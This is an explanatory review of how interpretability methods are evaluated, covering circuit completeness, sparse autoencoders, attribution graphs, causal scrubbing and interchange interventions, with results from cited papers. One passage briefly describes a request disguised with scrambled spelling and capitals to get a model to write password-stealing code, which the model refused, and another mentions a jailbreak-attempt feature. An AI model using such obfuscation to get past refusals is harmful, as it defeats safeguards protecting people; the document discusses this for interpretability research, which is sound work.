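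Shi and colleagues test the whole circuit and its individual edges instead of searching through combinations of parts. This makes their tests practical to run, but they can miss failures that appear only after ablating a particular combination.

### Narrow sets of prompts

A circuit can be complete for one set of prompts but incomplete for the task its name suggests. Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to design prompts on which it might fail. The circuit works by finding the repeated name, so they repeated both names by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" a third time instead did not hurt performance, so the drop was not caused simply by adding a sentence. On the prompts that repeated both names, the S-inhibition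 heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis of the original prompts does not cover.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this more widely. It divided four tasks into 32 variants, such as indirect-object sentences with three people, and found a circuit for each. Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, a circuit from one variant often failed on the other. The overlap between two circuits' edges did not reliably predict whether they would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

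Even a change of wording can change which circuit is found. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found a circuit for each of several prompts on which GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, the researchers patched one prompt's circuit to make the model favour plural verbs on another prompt, but it favoured singular verbs instead.

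The paper concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. Méloux and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. Their circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.799, well above the figure for resampling. But they did not paraphrase the verb prompts, where the two groups of templates appeared. *Demystifying Variance* suggests that a task could instead be defined as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. The circuit would then cover its task more fully, but the task might be narrower than "choosing the right verb".

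### Parts excluded from the start

Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads because only heads move information between positions. But the task also depends on the MLP layers. Without the MLP layers after the first, the model gave the wrong name a logit that was, on average, 1.1 higher than the correct name's.

Their completeness test could not have revealed this gap, because it ablated only heads in the circuit and left the MLP layers running in both the circuit and the model. A perfect incompleteness score would therefore have shown only that no heads were missing, given working MLP layers. Wang and colleagues list the effect of the MLP layers among the things they do not understand.

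### What a partial circuit can support

An explanation can be incomplete and still be correct about the parts it covers. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looks for small subnetworks that predict the next token from the current token alone, and states that its purposes do not require completeness in the 2022 sense. It uses the subnetworks as a minimal base to which researchers can add other circuits and test whether those circuits produce their own behaviours. A subnetwork can serve as this base as long as it works. The paper suggests the weaker criteria of sufficiency and necessity, partly because redundancy makes it hard to tell which parts are relevant.

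The indirect-object circuit was useful in a similar way. Wang and colleagues used it to find prompts that the model often gets wrong, although they concede that someone could have found these without it. The name movers copy "Mary" to the output, and that would remain true if researchers discovered another head that does the same.

This defence works for claims about what the listed parts do, but not for claims that nothing else does the same job or that the model would fail without a particular part.

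## Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs: how much they leave unexplained

Unlike attention heads and MLP layers, features come from a second network, which copies the model's activity imperfectly. An explanation made of features can therefore be incomplete in two ways. The features may not account for all of the activity, and the explanation may leave out some of the features.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

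A sparse autoencoder takes in a vector of the model's activity, *x*, such as the residual stream at one token. Its encoder converts *x* into a much longer list of feature activations, *z*, most of which are zero. Its decoder has one direction for each feature. It rebuilds the vector by multiplying each active feature's direction by its activation and adding up the results:

*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *a*)

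*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *E* and *D* are matrices of learned weights, *a* and *b* are learned offsets, and *f* replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimize

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 features, 32 times the number of entries in the vector, and between 80 and 320 of them were active at a time, depending on the setting.

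Nothing in this objective depends on what the model's later layers do with *x*.

### What the usual scores measure

The most direct score is *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the variance of *x*. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a dictionary that does no better than always outputting the average vector.

For the second score, researchers replace the model's real activity with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, divide the resulting increase in loss by the increase from replacing the activity with zeros. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with zeros. The ratio is 0.2/5 = 0.04, so the dictionary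 can be said to recover 96% of the loss. But a rise of 0.2 makes the correct next token about 18% less probable on (geometric) average. The 96% is high partly because using zeros raises the loss so much, just as an empty circuit that performs very badly raises a normalised faithfulness score.

Both scores depend only on the sum *x̂*, so they don't measure whether the dictionary divided the activity into the right pieces. Suppose the activity on some prompt is the vector (1, 1). One dictionary represents it with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with an activation of 1. Another uses a single feature pointing along the diagonal, with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Both rebuild (1, 1) exactly, so both leave the model's loss unchanged. If the two values often occur together, training favours the diagonal feature, because its activation incurs a smaller penalty than two activations that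 add up to 2. This is true even if one attention head in the next layer reads only the first number and another reads only the second.

### Good scores from the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues tested how often this matters by generating artificial activity from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder on the sums, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

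When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of them found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of activations for each input, found 99.9%. The researchers then made some directions much rarer than others, as features in real models seem to be. All four types now explained the same share of the variance, 71%, but the fourth found 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

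Nobody knows the correct features of a real language model, so for Gemma-2-2B Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. In one version the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another they could move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting values remained at least 0.8. In a third version the encoder's directions stayed random. The handicapped autoencoders scored almost as well as the ordinary ones:

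| Score | Ordinary | Handicapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability (whether a language model's description of a feature predicts when it is active) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing (whether individual features track known concepts) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (whether changing features makes precise edits to the model's output) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

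Calling the directions in the second version "random" slightly overstates the handicap. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value and still acquire a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting value, which is a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions. The experiment shows that these scores can't be used to certify a dictionary, even though one of them involves intervening on the model, but it doesn't show that ordinary training learns nothing.

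Heap and colleagues randomized the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's encoding. They sampled 100 features from each dictionary, had a language model describe them and tested whether the descriptions predicted where the features were active. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored about the same, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smaller models.

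Features from a network with random weights can score well for interpretability because the network still passes on information about which token it received, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The autoencoder may be describing the random network correctly, but a high interpretability score does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Comparing the spliced-in loss of the two networks does not show this either, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the reconstruction.

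These results weaken one of the original arguments for the method. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that learned features consistently scored higher than its baselines on automatic interpretability. That finding can be correct whether or not the model computes with those features.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

The number of features researchers choose to learn affects which ones they find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one, a method it calls stitching. Some of the larger dictionary's features resemble those already in the smaller one. Others are new, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The paper also trains autoencoders on the features' directions and finds that these can break the features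 down into smaller interpretable pieces. It concludes that training ever larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce one correct set of units for every purpose, and that the choice of size is subjective.

Features can also become less general as a dictionary grows, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found only features that each covered some. Features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

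Feature dictionaries can show *feature absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues have studied. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that does not activate on New York or Los Angeles because more specific features represent those two instead. Absorption undermines ablation tests, since someone who ablated the "US cities" feature on a prompt about New York would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the fact that New York is a US city.

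### From features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes activity at one place in the model. Explaining how features at one layer produce features at another also requires a way to handle the MLP layers, whose outputs are nonlinear functions of their inputs. A *transcoder* provides one by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using sparse features in between. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

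Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model. The small model's largest transcoder had 10 million features, with 88 active at a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. Haiku's largest had 30 million features, with 235 active, and its error was 21.7%.

They then built a *replacement model*, in which the transcoder's features substitute for the MLP layers. The small model's replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, errors build up from layer to layer, and the replacement is clearly a different model from the original.

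To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement by adding back each reconstruction error on that prompt as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position attends to the others) and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original model. This match is not evidence for the features, because the corrections would produce it even if the transcoder had learned nothing.

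The *attribution graph* is a diagram of this corrected model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the recorded errors. The weight of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. Because everything else is fixed, the weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. *Error nodes* have only outgoing edges. They influence the result, but the graph doesn't show where they came from or what they mean. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes.

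### Influence in a three-node graph

To measure how much flow starts there, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how strongly each node influences each other node along all possible paths. Consider a graph with a token T, a feature F and an output L. The feature receives all its input from T. The output has an edge of weight 3 from F and one of weight −1 from T. The method removes the signs and divides the weights by their total, so F supplies 0.75 of the output's input and T supplies 0.25. This gives the matrix *A*:

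| Share of input to | from T | from F | from L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

*A* covers paths of one step. Multiplying it by itself gives the paths of two steps, and here there is only one, from T through F to L, with a strength of 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. There are no longer paths, so *A*³ is zero. Adding up paths of every length gives the influence matrix:

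*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. In *B*, the influence of T on L is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the influence of F on L is 0.75, and the influence of T on F is 1. The token has an influence of 1 because everything in this graph ultimately comes from it.

Influence differs from net effect. In the example, the token's direct edge lowers the output and the path through F raises it, but *B* adds the magnitudes of the two effects, so they don't cancel.

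### The replacement and completeness scores

Now suppose the transcoder is imperfect, so that an error node E supplies 40% of the input to F and the token supplies the other 60%. The token's influence on the output falls to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, and the error node's influence is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30.

The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. Here it is 0.70.

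The *completeness score* is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes. Each node's weight is its influence on the output. L has a weight of 1 and receives nothing directly from E, so its share is 1. F has a weight of 0.75 and a share of 0.6. The score is (1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.83.

Completeness is the more lenient score because it gives partial credit. An error that enters early contaminates every path that later passes through it, but it counts against only the node that directly receives it. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, on a prompt that the model completes with "telephone":

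| Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

A rough calculation suggests why only one of the scores differs much. If 80% of every node's input is free of error, the error-free share after *n* steps is 0.8ⁿ. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. With error-free shares of 80% and 78% per step, those lengths would give replacement scores of 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual figures. The cross-layer transcoder may therefore score higher largely because its paths are shorter, rather than because it explains more at each step.

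Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, call both of these "sufficiency metrics". That name fits better than "completeness" because computing these scores doesn't involve removing anything from the model. Their scale also runs in the opposite direction from the removal ratio that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls completeness, where 0 is best.

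Both scores share the problem with reconstruction error. They measure how little of the influence comes from errors, so a dictionary that divided the activity into the wrong pieces could presumably score well as long as the pieces summed to the original activity.

### What pruning removes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. They then prune the edges in a similar way. For the purposes of the scores, the removed nodes count as errors. The prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", gives an idea of the cost:

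| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but lowers completeness by 0.17. A paper that reports a completeness score should therefore state whether the score is for the graph before or after pruning.

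The diagrams that readers usually see in *Circuit Tracing* show only a few groups of related features, which the researchers selected and named by hand. The published scores describe the larger graph behind each diagram. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure the sufficiency of the diagrams, because these often omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition.

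The unexplained share can be much larger in other models. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, made attribution graphs for an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], which processes the prompt and the picture in two parallel streams. Each graph explains the input to one feature. When that feature was in the picture stream, other features in the pruned graph supplied 46% of its input, error nodes 30%, and the model's inputs directly supplied 12%. Thresholds and pruning removed the rest. For features in the text stream, other features supplied 84%.

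### Testing the graph against the original model

Even a graph with no error nodes could be wrong about the mechanism. The transcoder learns to produce the same MLP outputs as the model on its training text, but it might compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test mechanistic faithfulness separately from sufficiency, by altering features in the original model.

In one experiment, researchers ablated every feature in the attribution graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how the activity of later features changed. They compared these changes with the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs of features in the same order. The graphs are thus a fairly good guide to which effects will be large, but the comparison ignored signs, so it did not test whether one feature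 excites or suppresses another.

Some of that agreement is to be expected. The researchers also fixed the attention patterns during their interventions, and under that condition the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the model's weights, so an experiment is almost bound to confirm it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the informative test is of indirect effects, such as whether suppressing A also reduces C when the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C.

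In a broader test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects on later activity. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of that error comes from differences in direction, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36 however the vectors are scaled. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions.

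These measurements did not vary with the sufficiency scores. Cosine similarity was about the same for cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, even though their replacement scores on the "telephone" prompt were 0.61 and 0.37 respectively. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the model's activity better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful to its mechanisms.

Shorter paths may even make a graph less faithful. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. It also has features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph collapses the Copenhagen features into the first layer and doesn't show the reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does work as the per-layer graph shows, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

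Experiments on individual graphs were mostly encouraging. According to the graph for 36 + 59, Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. But such tests are coarse, because the researchers usually altered whole groups of features, often had to push them to negative values to change the answer, and tried several ranges of layers before using the one with the greatest effect.

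Der and colleagues found a clearer case of the two kinds of test giving conflicting results. They ran 300 recorded chatbot conversations through the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and made graphs of its activity, combining all the tokens in each turn. For the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, they nudged the model along the direction of the feature at the start of the edge and measured the change in the input to the feature at the end. The effect almost always had the predicted sign, and larger edges tended to have larger effects. But as conversations became longer, the correlation between edges and effects fell while the completeness and replacement scores rose. Der and colleagues do not know why the scores rose. A researcher who relied on those scores would have put more trust in the graphs of long conversations, whose edges were less accurate.

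The scores also don't track how sensible a graph looks. Der and colleagues examined another recorded conversation, which ended with the chatbot repeating itself meaninglessly. Using features trained on the average activity of each turn, they could trace the output back through a feature for jailbreak attempts to earlier talk of nuclear weapons. With ordinary features, they traced it to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". Yet the ordinary features scored higher across the 300 conversations. The traces come from one hand-built example, and the more coherent explanation could still be wrong.

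### Gaps the scores do not register

Error nodes represent only the failures of the transcoder, so they do not account for anything that the method holds fixed. The attention patterns are the largest omission. Ameisen and colleagues give this example:

> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" in its first sentence and ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". It presumably uses induction heads, which look for an earlier "Aunt" and copy the word that followed. The graph connects the first "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Similarly, when Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended and picks option B, 1945, the graph traces the answer to a feature active just after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Even a graph with no error nodes could leave out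 such steps.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when an explanation depends on them. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining why the model attempts an answer requires explaining why the "can't answer" features are inactive. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

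Through such a search, Mazur and colleagues found a feature in their image generator that is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. Suppressing the dog features usually removed the dog, but a cat appeared in only 1 of 36 images. Inverting the cat-suppressing feature alone never produced a cat. Doing both produced a cat in 36% of images. The combined test used weaker settings than the separate tests, so it does not isolate the cat-suppressing feature's contribution. Still, a list of active dog features would not have given a reason to try the experiment.

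The scores do reflect the third gap that Ameisen and colleagues admit, which is that error nodes dominate some prompts. Haiku refused a request, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, to write a program that steals passwords. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Unusual prompts like this one differ most from the transcoder's training text, and they may be the ones that safety researchers most want to explain.

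### Neurons instead of features

Neurons are part of the model, so a graph made of neurons needs no error nodes. Researchers had mostly rejected neurons because they thought each one responds to too many unrelated things and that a circuit would need too many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* disputes the second point. It finds that a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B achieves nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness by removal on subject-verb agreement.

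Two changes made neurons competitive with features from sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, in which the neurons are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second change, a better method of ranking neurons called RelP, closed most of the remaining gap. If anything, the comparison favoured the autoencoders, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a node.

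Like attribution graphs, RelP ranks neurons using a simplified copy of the model with fixed attention patterns. Unlike them, it is tested on the original model, by mean-ablating either the chosen neurons or the other neurons while attention is free to respond. Researchers apply the same two tests to circuits of heads. Because the tests run on the original model, the results do not depend on whether the simplified copy is accurate. The attention heads still contribute to the results, since only neurons are candidates for the circuit and the heads keep running. The connections are harder to reduce than the neurons. With about 100,000 edges, faithfulness was just over 80%.

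Ameisen and colleagues had also compared features with neurons, and found that features did better on all their metrics. But they first discarded every neuron whose activity fell below a threshold. The neuron paper objects that they did not report the simpler comparison, which replaces transcoder features with neurons and keeps the rest of the method the same.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the paper's method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five groups altered the model's answer as expected, but changing the "state" group did not alter its top prediction. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person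 to interpret easily. Earlier evidence also suggests that neuron circuits vary greatly from prompt to prompt, which makes them harder to interpret.

Some evidence also suggests that individual neurons respond to unrelated things. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures how well a language model's description of a neuron predicts when the neuron is active, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Neurons from an ordinary transformer scored 0.565, and those from a much wider one scored 0.667. Training a model of that width to use only a few neurons at a time raised the score to 0.866. This suggests that the number of neurons in a circuit and the difficulty of describing each one are separate problems, and that changing how the model is trained may help with the second.

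## Testing what a part is said to compute

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality tests check whether the duplicate-token heads matter for this task, but not whether they signal that a name has occurred twice, because researchers ablate the heads without using any description of what they do. To test such a description, a researcher has to derive a prediction from it that would fail if the description were wrong.

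### Causal scrubbing

A description of a part implies that some differences between inputs do not matter to it. If a head signals only whether a name is repeated, replacing its activity on one prompt with a repeated name by its activity on another such prompt should not affect the model's performance. Lawrence Chan and colleagues turned this into a test in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In a single run, they replace activity everywhere the hypothesis implies that doing so is harmless, then measure how much of the model's performance remains.

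The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small graph whose nodes correspond to parts of the network. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, the network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D reports whether at least one check succeeded. Part C also feeds into D, but the hypothesis treats C and the third number as irrelevant. A test on the input (5, 6, 7) works backwards from the output:

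1. D should report "yes". Choose another input for which it should also report "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On (8, 0, 4), A should find "yes" and B "no". For A, choose any input whose first number exceeds 3, such as (6, 1, 9). For B, choose any input whose second number does not, such as (2, 3, 5).
3. A supposedly uses only the first number, so give it the 6 and take the other two numbers from a random input. Similarly, give B the 3 and fill in the rest at random.
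4. Run C on a random input.
5. Pass the results from A, B and C to D and compute the output.

If the hypothesis is right, the output is still "yes", even though nothing in the run came from (5, 6, 7). The researcher repeats this for many inputs and averages the results.

A simpler case shows how a wrong description can fail the test. Suppose a network consists of one part, which checks whether a digit from 0 to 9 exceeds 5, and a researcher claims that it checks whether the digit exceeds 3. This one-part circuit gets a perfect score on an ordinary faithfulness test, because the part runs as usual. Causal scrubbing replaces the digit with a random one from the same side of the claimed threshold. This never changes the answer for 0 to 3, which all give "no". But 4 and 5 give "no" while 6 to 9 give "yes", so for these six digits the answer stays the same with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9.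 Over all ten digits, it stays the same about 73% of the time.

If the researcher had made the overcautious claim that the part tracks the exact digit, the test would have swapped only identical digits and the score would have been 100%. The test lowers the score when a description ignores a difference that the network uses, but not when it includes a difference that the network ignores. It also cannot distinguish "exceeds 5" from "does not exceed 5", since both sort the digits into the same two groups.

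Chan and colleagues tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They claimed that three heads supply the answer. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. They then added claims about where these heads get their information:

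| Hypothesis | Performance that survived |
| --- | --- |
| The three heads' roles, plus the sources for the first two | 88% |
| The three heads' roles, plus the source for the third | 84% |
| All of these claims | 72% |

On this scale, 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled. The most detailed hypothesis did worst because it permitted the most replacements. Chan and colleagues conclude that this hypothesis is subtly wrong in several ways.

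They also tested the usual account of how induction heads find and copy an earlier continuation. In a two-layer model, only 35% of the performance survived. This rose to 86% when they revised the hypothesis to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive more information from the first layer. Some of that gain may reflect a more permissive hypothesis rather than a better one, because the test no longer scrambles the added routes, so the percentage means little without the exact hypothesis.

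A wrong hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the test cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A hypothesis can also score too well if it omits parts that lower performance, such as the negative name movers. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most.

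One of the method's developers later called its metric by far the most reasonable one, but saw the method's main contribution as negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research. The developer doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and suspected that the method had few users partly because it makes explanations look bad. Someone pointed out in reply that some explanations of toy models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic, had held up well.

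### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave performance intact, while *interchange interventions* include swaps that should change the answer, and test whether it changes to the right one. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *x* + *y*, stores the result at some location, and then adds *z*.

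Take the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, the intermediate sum for the first input is 3 and the output is 6. Replacing that intermediate sum with the one from the second input, 9, changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then makes the matching change in the network by running it on (4, 5, 6), saving the activity at the chosen location, and inserting it into a run on (1, 2, 3). Other hypotheses about the location predict different outputs:

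| What the location supplies to the rest of the network | Output after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| *x* + *y* | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| *x* only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| Nothing that it uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

This is activation patching with an exact prediction. Recording only whether the output changed would not distinguish the first three rows.

Some pairs are uninformative. If the second input were (2, 1, 6), its intermediate sum would also be 3, so the output should stay at 6 whether or not the network uses the location. Geiger and colleagues call a pair *impactful* if the swap changes the algorithm's output.

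The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they agree on every swap, for every intermediate variable, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning a simpler causal model that responds to matching interventions in the same way. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses this accuracy as its measure of "faithfulness", which therefore does not involve ablating a complement.

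Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT's accuracy was 88%, compared with 46% for an LSTM, an older type of network. They hypothesised that BERT first works out how matching phrases in the two sentences are related. To test this, they made swaps between all possible pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest subset within which every swap agreed with the algorithm. For almost every phrase relation they tested, BERT had a sizeable subset, while the LSTM's were much smaller. These results support the explanation for some of the examples, but not for BERT's behaviour on the whole task.

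### Variables spread across neurons

A network need not store each variable in its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that solves its task perfectly but fails some interchange interventions under one way of matching its parts to the algorithm's variables. Researchers therefore often use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs and convert the result back into ordinary activity. The 2023 paper introduced *distributed alignment search*, in which the map is a rotation. An optimiser adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

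Pîslar and colleagues used this search on GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, "add *x* and *y* first" fitted better than adding either other pair first, but still only partly.

One algorithm matched perfectly at every layer. It adds all three numbers in a single step and outputs the result, so it specifies no intermediate sum. It gets a perfect score because it specifies so little, as does the overcautious claim about the exact digit.

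Imperfect scores are also hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an accuracy of 70% means that an explanation is mostly right or that it could be completely misleading. They propose assigning different algorithms to different inputs, then reporting both the share of inputs that have a non-trivial algorithm and the accuracy of the combination. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, one combination covered 88% of them with perfect accuracy, while each of its algorithms covered less than half on its own. But the procedure chooses an algorithm for each input by how well it fits, so it does not explain why the network would switch between algorithms.

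### Fitting any algorithm to any network

A rotation is a fairly restrictive kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such restrictions, one can align essentially any network with any algorithm for its task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
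- At every layer, some setting of the activity produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the second assumption allows a flexible enough map to recover the input from the activity and compute the algorithm's variable from it. The third ensures that the map can then produce activity that makes the network give the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

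Sutter and colleagues trained such maps on Pythia models and the indirect-object task. Their algorithm's one intermediate variable records which of the two names is repeated. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers. Accuracy with linear maps followed the model's progress during training much more closely.

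They recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, because networks may store some information nonlinearly. In other cases, they see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but argue that it does not make causal abstraction useless. Even a contrived map gives the researcher real control over the network, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that every such implementation explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child uses a general judgement of sameness, we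 should expect the child to be able to judge whether two arrows match too.

Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Maps trained on prompts with one set of names had low accuracy on prompts with other names. They did very well on unseen prompts that used familiar names, so testing on new prompts was not enough to expose the problem. A useful held-out test therefore has to change something the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as which names appear.

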